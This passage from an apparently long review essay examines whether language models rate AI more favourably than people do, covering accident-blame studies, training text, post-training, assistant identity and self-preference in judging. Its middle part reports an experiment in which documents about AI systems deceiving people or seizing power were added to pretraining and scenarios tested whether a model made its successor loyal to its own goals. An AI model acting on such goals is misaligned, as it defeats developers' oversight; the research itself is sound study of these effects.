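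|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier accident: 325 people | 7.42 | 7.92 | +0.50 |
| Earlier accident: GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 | +0.71 |
| New accident: 259 people | 5.24 | 6.73 | +1.49 |
| New accident: GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | +2.92 |
| New accident: GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | +1.03 |

GPT-4 showed the same tendency as people in both accidents. GPT-3.5 showed it only in the new accident and did not judge the drivers significantly differently in the earlier one. The pattern was the same when the question was how far the driver had caused the death.

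In the new accident, the gap between blame for the machine and blame for the human driver was twice as large for GPT-4 as for people, because GPT-4 blamed the human driver much less than people did. It blamed the machine almost exactly as much (6.72 against people's 6.73). The paper's standardised effect sizes, 3.05 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for people, exaggerate the contrast because they divide each gap by the spread of the answers, and GPT-4's answers varied far less than people's.

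The two versions also differed in more than the label, because the question in the machine version was how much to blame "the automated driving system and its manufacturer". A manufacturer might deserve more blame for a fault in its product than a driver deserves for a momentary mistake.

Another experiment supports this doubt. Chu and colleagues took four accidents from an American study, with causes such as a falling tree, and asked the models about the car alone. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's, each by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it assigned the driverless car less responsibility than the human driver in two of the four accidents, and GPT-3.5 did so in all four. The American participants had assigned the car more. The models' stated reasons were that a car has no intentions or consciousness and that its developers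 share the responsibility. The extra blame in the table may therefore fall largely on the manufacturer.

Chu and colleagues point out that judging a machine more harshly may reflect a higher standard for advanced technology, or useful pressure to improve it, rather than prejudice. Neither model was consistently more lenient towards machines than towards people.

### What decides the direction

Models do not favour AI in every context. A general preference should have raised the scores of AI-labelled stories and papers and reduced the blame for driverless cars, but most of these effects went the other way. The high salary estimates for AI jobs are consistent with this, because they concern AI as a field of work. Many people would presumably expect a machine-learning engineer to earn a lot and also expect an AI-written sonnet to be dull. These results don't show how models judge unlabelled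 AI-written text, which they may prefer for its style.

The AI's role in a task seems to matter more than the subject. In the bets, algorithms did best as forecasters with a visible record, even for films or romantic partners, and worst against the human expert on heart disease, a medical question with a factual answer. The bets therefore don't divide simply into objective tasks, where models favour AI, and subjective ones, where they don't. AI fared badly as the author of a literary text or a whole research paper, but not as an assistant to human authors.

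The bias is probably smaller when models can assess quality for themselves. In the literary study, swapping the labels reversed the models' arguments about clarity in 9% of cases, compared with about 30% for arguments about word choice or formal rules. In the betting test, the preference for algorithms shrank as models became better at reading the records. If this explanation is right, labels should matter most where quality is hard to check, as it is for most advice.

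The studies tested models of different ages, which makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the accidents in 2023. Trust ratings strongly favoured human experts in 2024 but were roughly neutral by 2026. Of the results here, only the reviews of research papers come from models released in the second half of 2026. Researchers could separate the effect of the task from that of the model by giving the same current models a story, a forecast and an accident to judge under identical plain labels, and varying how much evidence of quality each model sees.

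## Training text as an explanation

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models favour AI partly because much published text associates it with growth, innovation and promise. A model that learns to predict such text also learns the association, so "artificial" becomes a likely continuation of a phrase like "the most exciting field today is". Users' questions about careers or benefits resemble that text, which makes the model more likely to repeat the association. Trabelsi and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results and did not test it.

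This explanation can be tested. If it is right, a base model, which has only been through pretraining, should already favour AI. Models should answer more like the people who write about AI than like the public, and these groups can differ a good deal, as the German experts and public did. A model trained on different text about AI should answer differently. A model's answers should also be favourable or wary on the same topics as its training text.

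### What people publish about AI

Researchers have measured news better than any other part of the training text. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected English-language articles that mentioned AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 large news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They kept 8,924 that were mainly about AI and, for comparison, drew 4,000 that mentioned AI but were mainly about something else. They then used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to classify each article's tone and state its moral, the lesson a reader would take from it.

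In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other three regions. North American articles also drew more morals about caution, with words such as "risk", "greed" and "bias", and fewer about progress or cooperation. Most of this difference came from the generally more negative tone of the North American press. The gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 once Piper and Pearman controlled for the tone of the articles.

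The comparison articles matter more for the training-text account. In North America 40.8% of them were negative, and in the other regions 14.9% to 24.5% were. These figures are higher than those for AI articles, so the same newspapers wrote less negatively about AI than about other things. Even a press with a reputation for alarm could therefore teach a model to associate AI with a relatively positive tone. But the comparison articles all contained the search terms, if only in a name such as Air India, so they may not represent news in general. And if GPT-4o and Gemini favour AI, they may have rated the AI articles too positively, which would also produce this pattern. Human annotators checked the keywords for 100 articles but not the tone.

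The tone also depended on the industry. North American articles about AI were mostly negative when they concerned politics, law, media or entertainment. They were more positive when they concerned healthcare, semiconductors, retail or finance, the group that people are asking about when they ask a model where to invest.

Other reviews find the same mixture over longer periods. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that found both hope for AI in areas such as healthcare and growing concern about losing control of it. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), news stories worldwide continued to promote AI but increasingly mentioned inequality, surveillance and bias. Chinese state-aligned media, by contrast, were consistently upbeat and hardly mentioned risks.

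News is only part of a model's training text. Job advertisements, course brochures, company blogs and investment newsletters probably matter more for advice about careers and money, and their writers usually have something to sell. Such text seems to me the most likely source of a favourable tilt, but nobody appears to have measured the tone of text about AI across an entire training set.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count of AI-related text. Its filter for such text flagged 9.3% of a large collection of web pages. That figure doesn't measure tone, and it is probably too high because the filter reacted to single words such as "transformer". One document it flagged was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course.

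### An experiment that changed the text

Tice and colleagues built the filter for the most direct experiment so far on how text about AI affects a model. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters whose training differed mainly in the text about AI. They trained the first on ordinary web text, and the second on ordinary web text with the flagged documents replaced by other text. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus millions of documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and for the other, they described AI systems that face the same temptations and behave well.

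The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the AI designs its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The score is the share of answers in which the model chose the bad action. The added documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts, but not those drawn from a textbook.

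| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The documents about good AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios they had not covered and mostly survived post-training. So text about AI can change how a model answers questions about AI, even when it is a small part of the training text.

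Ordinary web text, however, seems to have had the opposite effect from the one a simple pro-AI account would predict. The model trained on it predicted worse behaviour from an AI than the model trained on text with almost nothing about AI. Part of this difference may come from the order of the answer options. The researchers presented every scenario in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to pick by position, which would pull its score up towards 50%. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, because each run is expensive, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

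Tice and colleagues also found that when they added the documents only in the last stretch of pretraining, about a tenth as many had a larger effect on the base models. Bad choices rose to 74% with documents about bad AI and fell to 1% with documents about good AI. If the same holds for attitudes, the material a developer selects for the end of pretraining could affect them more than the average tone of the web does.

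The experiment measured how a model acts when cast as an AI, not how it rates AI as a technology or a career. A model could predict that an AI will behave well and still give AI a low rating as a degree subject. The added documents were also far more concentrated than anything on the web, with more than 2,700 for each scenario.

The researchers have released the models, so others could run the missing tests, such as having the model trained without text about AI estimate salaries under AI and other job titles. A smaller premium for the AI titles would support the training-text account, though the model might just have learned too little about the jobs. A better experiment would keep the amount of text about AI constant and change only its tone.

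### Whether the gap exists before post-training

Trabelsi and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results cannot show at which stage of training a preference for AI arose. Base models are difficult to test because they continue text instead of answering questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama and OLMo base models gave no yes-or-no answers to score when asked directly. Researchers can instead end the prompt with "Answer: (" and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, as Tice and colleagues did for a personality test.

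Studies of other biases give conflicting hints about what such a test would find. *SoundnessBench* (2026) examined whether models can recognise weak research proposals. A Qwen base model correctly identified 19.0% of the unsound proposals and 92.5% of the sound ones. The instruction-tuned version scored 19.2% and 92.8%, so the excessive optimism was there before post-training. Changing the prompt made far more difference than the training stage. With a harsher prompt, the base model correctly identified 98.7% of the unsound proposals but only 3.4% of the sound ones.

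*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces reasoning errors mainly to pretraining. When different base models were trained on each other's instruction data, their biases resembled those of models with the same pretraining more than those of models with the same instruction data.

Training text seems to explain political and social attitudes less well. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base and finished models from seven developers. For six of the seven, post-training moved the answers towards the developer's country or region, while the base models were often much more neutral. Research summarised in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also found that base models had much weaker preferences between job applicants based on sex, race and disability.

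If attitudes to AI follow these patterns, training text would explain some results better than others. An inflated salary estimate resembles an error of judgement, so it may well come from pretraining. A statement that AI will do more good than harm is closer to a political opinion, so post-training could influence it more. This is only an analogy, and a bias about AI might follow neither pattern.

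Even if a base model rated AI favourably, that would not completely rule out post-training as the cause. Developers increasingly add text written by language models to pretraining data, so a base model may pick up the attitudes of an earlier assistant. The gap would then exist before the new model's post-training, but would have come from the earlier assistant's post-training.

### What lies close to "Artificial Intelligence" inside a model

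In the January version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues looked for the stored association itself. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the vector at the last token of a phrase naming an academic field with the vector at the last token of a generic prompt about academic fields. They used "Artificial Intelligence" and 13 comparison fields, with ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative prompts.

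The comparison used cosine similarity. For two vectors *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

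"Artificial Intelligence" was closest to the generic prompts whether they were positive, neutral or negative. This indicates prominence rather than approval, and Trabelsi and colleagues likewise described the result as centrality, not liking. In an invented example, AI might have a similarity of 0.70 with both the positive and the negative prompts, while law has 0.60 with both. AI is closer in each case, but the model associates neither field more with praise than with criticism. A measure of approval would subtract each field's similarity with the negative prompts from its similarity with the positive ones, then compare that difference between fields.

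Even the claim about prominence is uncertain. In spaces with very many dimensions, some vectors lie close to many others for geometrical reasons, an effect known as hubness, which the researchers acknowledged. "Artificial Intelligence" might be such a hub without being the model's typical example of an academic field. The test also could not show whether pretraining had put the phrase in that position, because all 12 models were instruction-tuned. The current version of the paper omits the test.

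Prominence could still explain part of the models' advice. If AI is the first field models mention whenever a prompt asks about fields, it will top many lists of recommendations even if the models don't rate it highly. It should then also appear often when users ask for the five most overrated subjects or the worst investments, which would be easy to check. Prominence explains the salary results less well, since a familiar job title doesn't necessarily suggest a high salary.

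### How a question brings AI up

The last step in this explanation has some support from an experiment on a different subject. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question often makes a model reason before it answers. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text and found that an instruction's effect can depend on associations learned from that text, not only on the meaning of its words.

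Phrases such as "top five" and "right now" might work in the same way. Since 2022 they have presumably appeared in many articles that recommend AI, so they could lead a model to mention AI whatever the rest of the question says. According to Trabelsi and colleagues, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* (anonymous, under review in 2026) traces the origins of AI recommendations and finds that superlatives and references to the present make models recommend AI more often. They do not describe its method or say where it locates those origins.

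Training text could explain the finding, but so could the model taking the question to be about what is in fashion. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could train a small model on text that pairs such phrases with another subject, as in the "duck duck goose" experiment, and see whether its recommendations change.

### Warnings and fiction in the same text

Training text also covers mass unemployment, surveillance and machines that kill their makers. A model that averaged everything written about AI would not clearly rate it favourably.

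The best reply is that models draw on different parts of their training text for different questions, rather than averaging all of it. A question about degrees resembles careers pages, and a question about extinction resembles the debate on AI risk. This would explain why models recommend AI so readily but estimated a substantial risk of catastrophe in Kauk's study. It could also explain why they rate a story lower when it is labelled as AI-written, since the web contains many complaints about such stories.

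The reply makes the account harder to refute, however, because almost any answer about AI resembles something already published, and a researcher who looks for matching text afterwards will usually find it. To test the account properly, researchers have to measure the text first. They could take a model whose training data is public, measure how favourably that data describes each of the 71 developments in the German survey, and use those measurements to predict the model's ratings before asking for them.

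Broader comparisons offer little support for the account so far. Chinese state-aligned media rarely mention the risks of AI, but Kauk found slightly higher extinction estimates from Chinese developers' models than from American ones. Research cited by Piper and Pearman found that news about AI has become more negative, yet a model's release date made no measurable difference to its estimate. Neither result is strong evidence against the account, because Chinese developers presumably use a lot of English text and new models are still trained on old articles. But the results don't fit a crude version of the account, in which the tone of the press passes straight into the model.

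The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that text warning about AI does not simply offset text praising it. Before post-training, the model that had read extra documents about bad AI made the most bad choices. After identical post-training, it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary text (27% against 35%). One explanation the researchers consider is that a model has to learn what bad behaviour looks like before post-training can steer it away. When the documents came only at the end of pretraining, the pattern reversed, and the model still made bad choices 46% of the time after post-training.

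Fiction may influence models less than its fame suggests. Tice and colleagues also rewrote old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind and dependable AI companion. Training on these stories reduced bad choices much less than training on the documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things. Stories about murderous computers might have a similarly weak effect for the same reason, but the researchers tested only stories with friendly AI.

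### Model-written text in later training

Trabelsi and colleagues add that the process could reinforce itself, as models write favourably about AI, their text spreads across the web, and later models are trained on it. They cite research showing that models trained repeatedly on model-written text produce less varied output, which could turn a temporary tendency to favour AI into a lasting one.

No experiment has shown this loop for attitudes to AI, so it remains a conjecture. Tice and colleagues showed that text written by some models can change another model's behaviour, but they designed their documents to do so. For the loop to operate with ordinary web text, model-written pages would have to be more favourable to AI than the human pages they displace, and enough of them would have to get past developers' filters. Each generation of models would then also have to be more favourable than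 the last. Researchers could check this by asking successive base models from one developer the same questions.

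## Post-training and the assistant role as an explanation

A pretrained model will continue an essay about AI in whatever tone it began, enthusiastic or hostile. Post-training makes the model answer in a single voice, which may be more favourable to AI than the pretraining text was. Any such shift could be an unintended result of rewarding agreeable answers on every subject or of teaching the model to speak as an AI, or it could be deliberate, if the company wants AI to look good.

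### How preference training works

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference training comes next. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the standard formula for the chance that a rater chooses A is

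P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The developer then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, balancing score and penalty optimally multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(*d*/*k*), where *k* is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two answers about AI in schools are equally accurate, but one is more upbeat and raters choose it 55% of the time. The formula gives a score difference of 0.20. If the model originally gave both answers equally often and *k* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the upbeat answer by about 7.4, and the model now gives it 88% of the time. Training has greatly amplified the raters' slight preference, although nobody asked for praise of AI.

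This invented example assumes that raters like favourable answers about AI. Researchers could test this by scoring pairs of answers with a published reward model. The answers in each pair would differ only in how favourable they are, and some pairs would be about AI and others about other subjects.

Supervised fine-tuning may matter more than preference training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether a cue in the prompt could pull a model away from an answer it would otherwise get right. Pretrained models almost never followed such cues. The share of cases in which the cue changed the answer rose from 5.3% to 57.7% with supervised fine-tuning, the largest change at any stage. A detector for these biases, applied to the model's internal activations, worked about as well after that stage (0.755, where 0.5 is chance)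 as in the finished model (0.759).

If attitudes to AI develop in the same way, the sample answers are as plausible a cause as the raters. The paper considers the objection that part of the rise may reflect greater sensitivity to instructions of every kind. That sensitivity also matters for surveys, because the models that Bush and colleagues told not to write negative sentences were finished assistants, which had learned to follow prompts.

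### Agreeable and socially approved answers

People in surveys tend to agree with statements whatever they say, a habit known as acquiescence bias. Suppose that a model has this habit, which adds *a* to every agreement rating, and also a tilt towards AI, which adds *t* to benefit ratings and takes *t* off risk ratings. Then

error on benefits = *a* + *t*

error on risks = *a* − *t*

The habit of agreeing (*a*) is half the sum of the two errors, and the tilt (*t*) is half their difference. A model that overstates both benefits and risks by 0.4 points has *a* = 0.4 and *t* = 0, so it doesn't favour AI. GPT-5.2 came close to this pattern when it answered as a teacher. Grok without reasoning overstated the benefits but matched the teachers on risks, which would require a tilt as large as its habit of agreeing.

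Direct evidence that models have a habit of agreeing is mixed. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models nine tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish, and varied the wording of each question. When asked to choose between two options, such as "valid" and "void", GPT-4o chose the first for 63% of the English texts, but it said yes for only 37% when asked whether the first option was correct. Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

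The published counts support a different reading. A consistent model would say yes to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so its shares of "yes" answers to the two questions should add up to 100%.

| Model, English texts | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
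| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

By this test, four of the five models said yes too often, as people with acquiescence bias do. Braun reaches the opposite conclusion partly by comparing how often a model answered "no" to the "disagree" question with how often it had chosen the second option, although "no" to that question means choosing the first. The two-option question also always listed the same option first, so GPT-4o's fall from 63% to 37% may partly reflect a preference for the first option. The totals exceed 100% for all five models in Polish but for only two in German. The questions were about legal documents, and models might agree more or less readily when the statement is an opinion about AI.

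Models may also prefer answers that society approves of. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer ten questions from a US election survey as 5,441 simulated respondents. The topics included refugees, gun regulation and health insurance. For nine questions the researchers identified the socially approved answer, such as more public spending to help people pay for health insurance. They then measured

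desirability gap = (simulated score − human score) / range of the scale

where a higher score means a more approved answer. For questions without an ordered scale, the score is the share who chose the approved answer and the range is 1. The average gap was +0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, +0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and +0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B. The figure for Llama-3.1-70B hides errors in both directions, since its average absolute gap was 0.178.

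The approved answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so a political lean could produce similar gaps. Attempts to remove the bias had mixed results. Asking in neutral words what "this respondent" would think reduced the average absolute gap by 0.065 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.050 for GPT-4.1-mini, but increased it by 0.043 for Llama-3.1-70B. Promising that nobody would judge the answers, a standard practice in surveys of people on sensitive subjects, increased GPT-4.1-mini's gap by 0.065.

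Chapala and colleagues suspect that the bias comes largely from developers' efforts to suppress harmful stereotypes, but they tested no base models, and none of their questions concerned AI. It is harder to tell which answer society approves of when the question is about AI, because enthusiasm about software that saves teachers time and concern about pupils' privacy are both respectable. Before testing any model, researchers could ask people to rate how acceptable each answer sounds. If those ratings predicted the models' errors better than the answers' favourability to AI did, the models would be favouring respectable answers rather than AI.

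### The assistant identity

Post-training also gives the model a character. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that developers have trained the models on conversations in which they play only one participant, the assistant. Businesses that build on a model can change the character through a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model it is a bot called Fred.

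When a model answers as an AI assistant, asking it whether AI is useful is close to asking whether it is useful itself. A model that has learned to present itself as helpful might therefore present AI in general that way. However, assistants also learn to admit their limits. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision of the rules added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A model trained to be modest could rate AI-written stories lower as a result. The assistant role could therefore explain why models accept AI as an assistant to authors but rate it lower as the author. But this explanation was fitted to known results, so it deserves little credit until it predicts new ones.

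Existing surveys of models' opinions of AI did not compare an AI identity with a human one, so they are little help in testing whether the assistant role explains those opinions. The experiment by Tice and colleagues did not make that comparison either, but it found that the training text about AI systems changed how a model acted when it was given the role of an AI. This suggests that the identity and the training text may work together.

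If a finished model's favourability gap shrank when it answered as a human adviser instead of an AI assistant, the assistant identity would be part of the cause. If the gap stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because post-training may fix attitudes so firmly that a prompt can't shift them. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found something similar for politics, where none of the different prefixes put before the questions moved the finished models to the other side of the political spectrum.

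A stronger test would vary the identity a model learns in training. Researchers could post-train two copies of a small base model on the same answers, teaching one to speak as an AI and the other as a human librarian. Any lasting difference in how the two rate AI would then come from the identity, apart from chance differences between training runs.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's written rules do not support the idea that it asks its models to promote AI. The 2025 version forbids the assistant from steering users towards "an agenda of its own" or pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the assistant points out that the free plan may be enough. The assistant should also write a critique of OpenAI for keeping its models closed if a user asks for one. On contested subjects,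 it should give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, already listed "Assume an objective point of view" among the default behaviours. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The company's summary of the August 2026 revision mentions no change to any of this. The rules apply only to OpenAI's models, and Anthropic, for example, has a separate constitution for Claude.

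The introduction to the same rules is far from neutral about AI. OpenAI writes there that it expects AI to become "a foundational technology for society" and lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. In the 2026 article, OpenAI explains that these goals are not direct instructions to the model but should help settle how ambiguous rules apply. The company's outlook could affect answers in this way, though nobody has shown that it does.

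Written rules are evidence of what a company wants, but its models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It says this is because training can lag behind the rules, cannot cover every situation, and can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. A habit of agreeing would be one such accident, because under the rules the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything.

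OpenAI also publishes a set of test scenarios for the rules and reports that its models' compliance has improved over time. The scenarios cover as many rules as possible, with a few examples for each. They can show whether a model refuses to criticise OpenAI, but a bias of two or three tenths of a point on a five-point scale would show up only in an average over many questions about AI.

Questionnaires also force models to take a stance, although under the rules the assistant should generally explain the different views on a moral question without taking one. When a user insists that it choose a side, OpenAI's example of a good answer is to flip an imaginary coin. A model that followed this advice would have no stable opinion on whether AI does more good than harm, and its survey rating could depend on small details of wording.

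The rules may even reduce recommendations of AI in investment advice. When asked whether to buy a particular company's shares, the assistant should mention that broad index funds serve most people better. In the lists Trabelsi and colleagues collected, AI appeared far less often in investment advice than in advice about study. Such training could be part of the reason, although some of the investment questions also allowed few answers involving AI.

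Kauk's results are evidence against a deliberate campaign to make AI look safe, because the models neither dismissed the risk of catastrophe nor blamed it on human misuse. The results don't rule out a company encouraging optimism about AI's everyday benefits while letting its models discuss extinction frankly.

### The same model before and after post-training

It would be most informative to ask a base model and its finished version the same questions about AI, but no published study appears to have done this. The closest study, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on seven political questions. On most questions, tuning had only a small or moderate effect. It reversed the sign of Llama 3.1 70B's bias score on a question about digitalisation, but digitalisation is much broader than AI, and a score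 close to zero can change sign without changing much.

Comparisons of base and finished models agree more on party politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested three model families and found that the base models mixed conservative and liberal answers almost evenly, while the finished models were as consistent as strongly partisan voters. In *Only a Little to the Left*, the base versions of all three open-weight model families were close to neutral, and post-training likewise moved them to the left.

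*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) measured how much more positively models wrote about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump. On neutral questions, the average difference was 0.127 for three base models and 0.184 for their post-trained versions. On questions about the negative aspects of the candidates' policies, it rose from 0.012 to 0.117. Post-training therefore strengthened a preference these models already had, most of all on the questions about negative aspects. If post-training affects how models write about AI in the same way, the change would be easiest to find in their answers about AI's drawbacks.

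Results for errors of judgement are less consistent. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that post-training increased most of the cognitive biases it tested, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* traced such biases mainly to pretraining. Both could be right if post-training determines how often a model makes the errors that pretraining made it prone to. In *SoundnessBench*, post-training barely changed the Qwen model's optimism but made it slightly harder to sway. Under a harsh prompt, the post-trained version recognised 17.2% of the sound proposals, compared with 3.4% for the base model.

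A neutral score from a base model can be misleading, because the model may not be answering the question. The ideology study excluded Mistral Nemo because its base version chose answers entirely by their position in the list. Suppose a base model chooses 30% of its answers by content, favouring AI in 70% of those, and picks the rest by position. If the order of the options is balanced, it will give the favourable answer in 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56% of cases. If post-training raises the share of content-based answers to 95%, the figure rises to 69%, although the model's preference hasn't changed.

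Using text that base models can continue naturally would reduce this problem. A researcher could give a base model the start of a job advertisement, with either an AI title or another title, and compare the salaries it writes. The post-trained version could complete the same advertisements. If both versions showed the same premium for AI titles, post-training could not be the source.

### AI compared with other technologies

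Even a gap that appeared only after post-training might have little to do with AI, because a model trained to be positive could rate every technology more highly than people do. To find out, researchers would ask people and models matching questions about AI and, for instance, nuclear power and gene editing, and calculate

AI-specific gap = gap for AI − average gap for the other technologies

If a model's gap is +0.40 for AI, +0.35 for nuclear power and +0.25 for gene editing, the AI-specific part is +0.10, measured against the average of the other two. Most of the model's apparent preference for AI would then be a tendency to rate technology favourably in general, or to match expert opinion if experts rate all three more favourably than the public does. Trabelsi and colleagues made a narrower comparison between AI and other computing programs, but it concerned numbers of graduates, not opinions.

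Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison, since decades of argument about accidents and waste have shaped what people write about it. Gene editing is closer to AI in novelty. Using several technologies would prevent the result from depending on the reputation of one. Testing base and finished models on all of them would help to distinguish the explanations:

| When the gap appears | For AI only | For other technologies too |
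|---|---|---|
| Already in the base model | Favourable text about AI | Favourable text about technology in general |
| Only after post-training | Assistant identity or the developer's aims | A general habit of positive answers |

If a gap appeared only for AI and only after post-training, either the company's commercial interests or the assistant's identity could still explain it. To test these explanations, a university could post-train a public base model using raters with no stake in AI companies. If the resulting assistant still rated AI too favourably, commercial interests would be an unlikely cause, and researchers could then change the assistant's identity to see whether the gap disappeared.

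## Preference for the model's own text, name and maker

A model that answers as an AI assistant might rate AI highly because it favours itself. Experiments have found several kinds of self-preference, most of them for a model's own writing, name or maker. These preferences don't by themselves explain a high rating for AI as a technology or a career.

### What counts as self-preference

A model might favour its own text, any language model's text, its own name or maker, or AI as a whole. Evidence for one of these preferences doesn't establish the others. For example, a model judging text that favours the polished prose of language models will choose a rival model's text over a person's. A model that always ranks its maker's products first may still give AI a low rating as a career.

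Better text deserves to win more often, so the measure has to allow for quality:

self-preference = rate at which the model picks its own item − rate expected from quality alone

Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own and one by another model, and picks its own 70 times. Reliable human raters, who don't know which model wrote which answer, prefer the first model's answer in 60 pairs. The model's self-preference is 70% − 60% = 10 percentage points. A researcher who assumed the two sets of answers were equally good would expect 50% and report 20 points instead.

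Incompetence can also look like self-preference, because a model that gets a question wrong may miss the same mistake in anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own inferior answer with how often it picks a similarly inferior answer from another model. If the rates were 40% and 35%, only the 5-point difference would count as self-preference.

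### Descriptions written by people and by models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models favour goods described by a language model. They used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each product, GPT-4 reduced the human-written description to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new description from the list. The judging model saw both descriptions and recommended one product. Both described the same product, so only the writing could give the model a reason to prefer one.

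The researchers also showed the pairs to people without telling them which text came from a model. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the model-written text.

| Item and author of its text | Models' choices | People's choices | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | +53 |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | +17 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | +12 |
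| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | +37 |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | +11 |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

If people's choices are a fair measure of quality, the last column shows the models' excess preference for model-written text. This excess is very large for products and modest for papers and films. The film results are harder to interpret because the models wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so the two summaries could differ in content as well as style.

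The human comparison is weak. It used 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, who could answer "no preference". An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), counted those answers in the total, which lowers the share for model-written text. Without those answers, people's preference for GPT-4's abstracts in that version rises from 60% to 65%, but their preference for its product descriptions rises only from 28% to 30%, so the way of counting can't explain the gap for products.

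Models also tend to pick whichever item comes first. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 chose the first product in 74.68% of trials. This figure comes from only 79 valid trials, and they can't be the same trials that gave GPT-4's 88% preference for its own product descriptions in that version. Each text came first in half the trials, so a model that picks its own text 88% of the time can pick the first option at most 50% + 12% = 62% of the time. The published version, with 217 valid trials, gives 56.68% for products, though GPT-4 still chose the first film in 73.46% of trials.

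Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing by position should not favour either author. The habit can still make a preference look weaker than it is, as it does in base models that choose answers this way.

These results concern AI text in general more than a model's own text. In the 2024 version, Mixtral-8x22B, another company's model, chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 95% of trials, more often than GPT-4 itself did.

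### Résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) compared the two preferences directly and controlled for quality in two ways. It used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. For each résumé, each model wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the text, then saw its summary beside the original and chose the one it rated stronger.

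One control was a regression that adjusted for measurable features of the summaries, including length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and closeness in meaning to the rest of the résumé. If *β* is the advantage that remains for the model's own summary, in log-odds, then

bias = e^*β* / (1 + e^*β*) − 1 / (1 + e^*β*)

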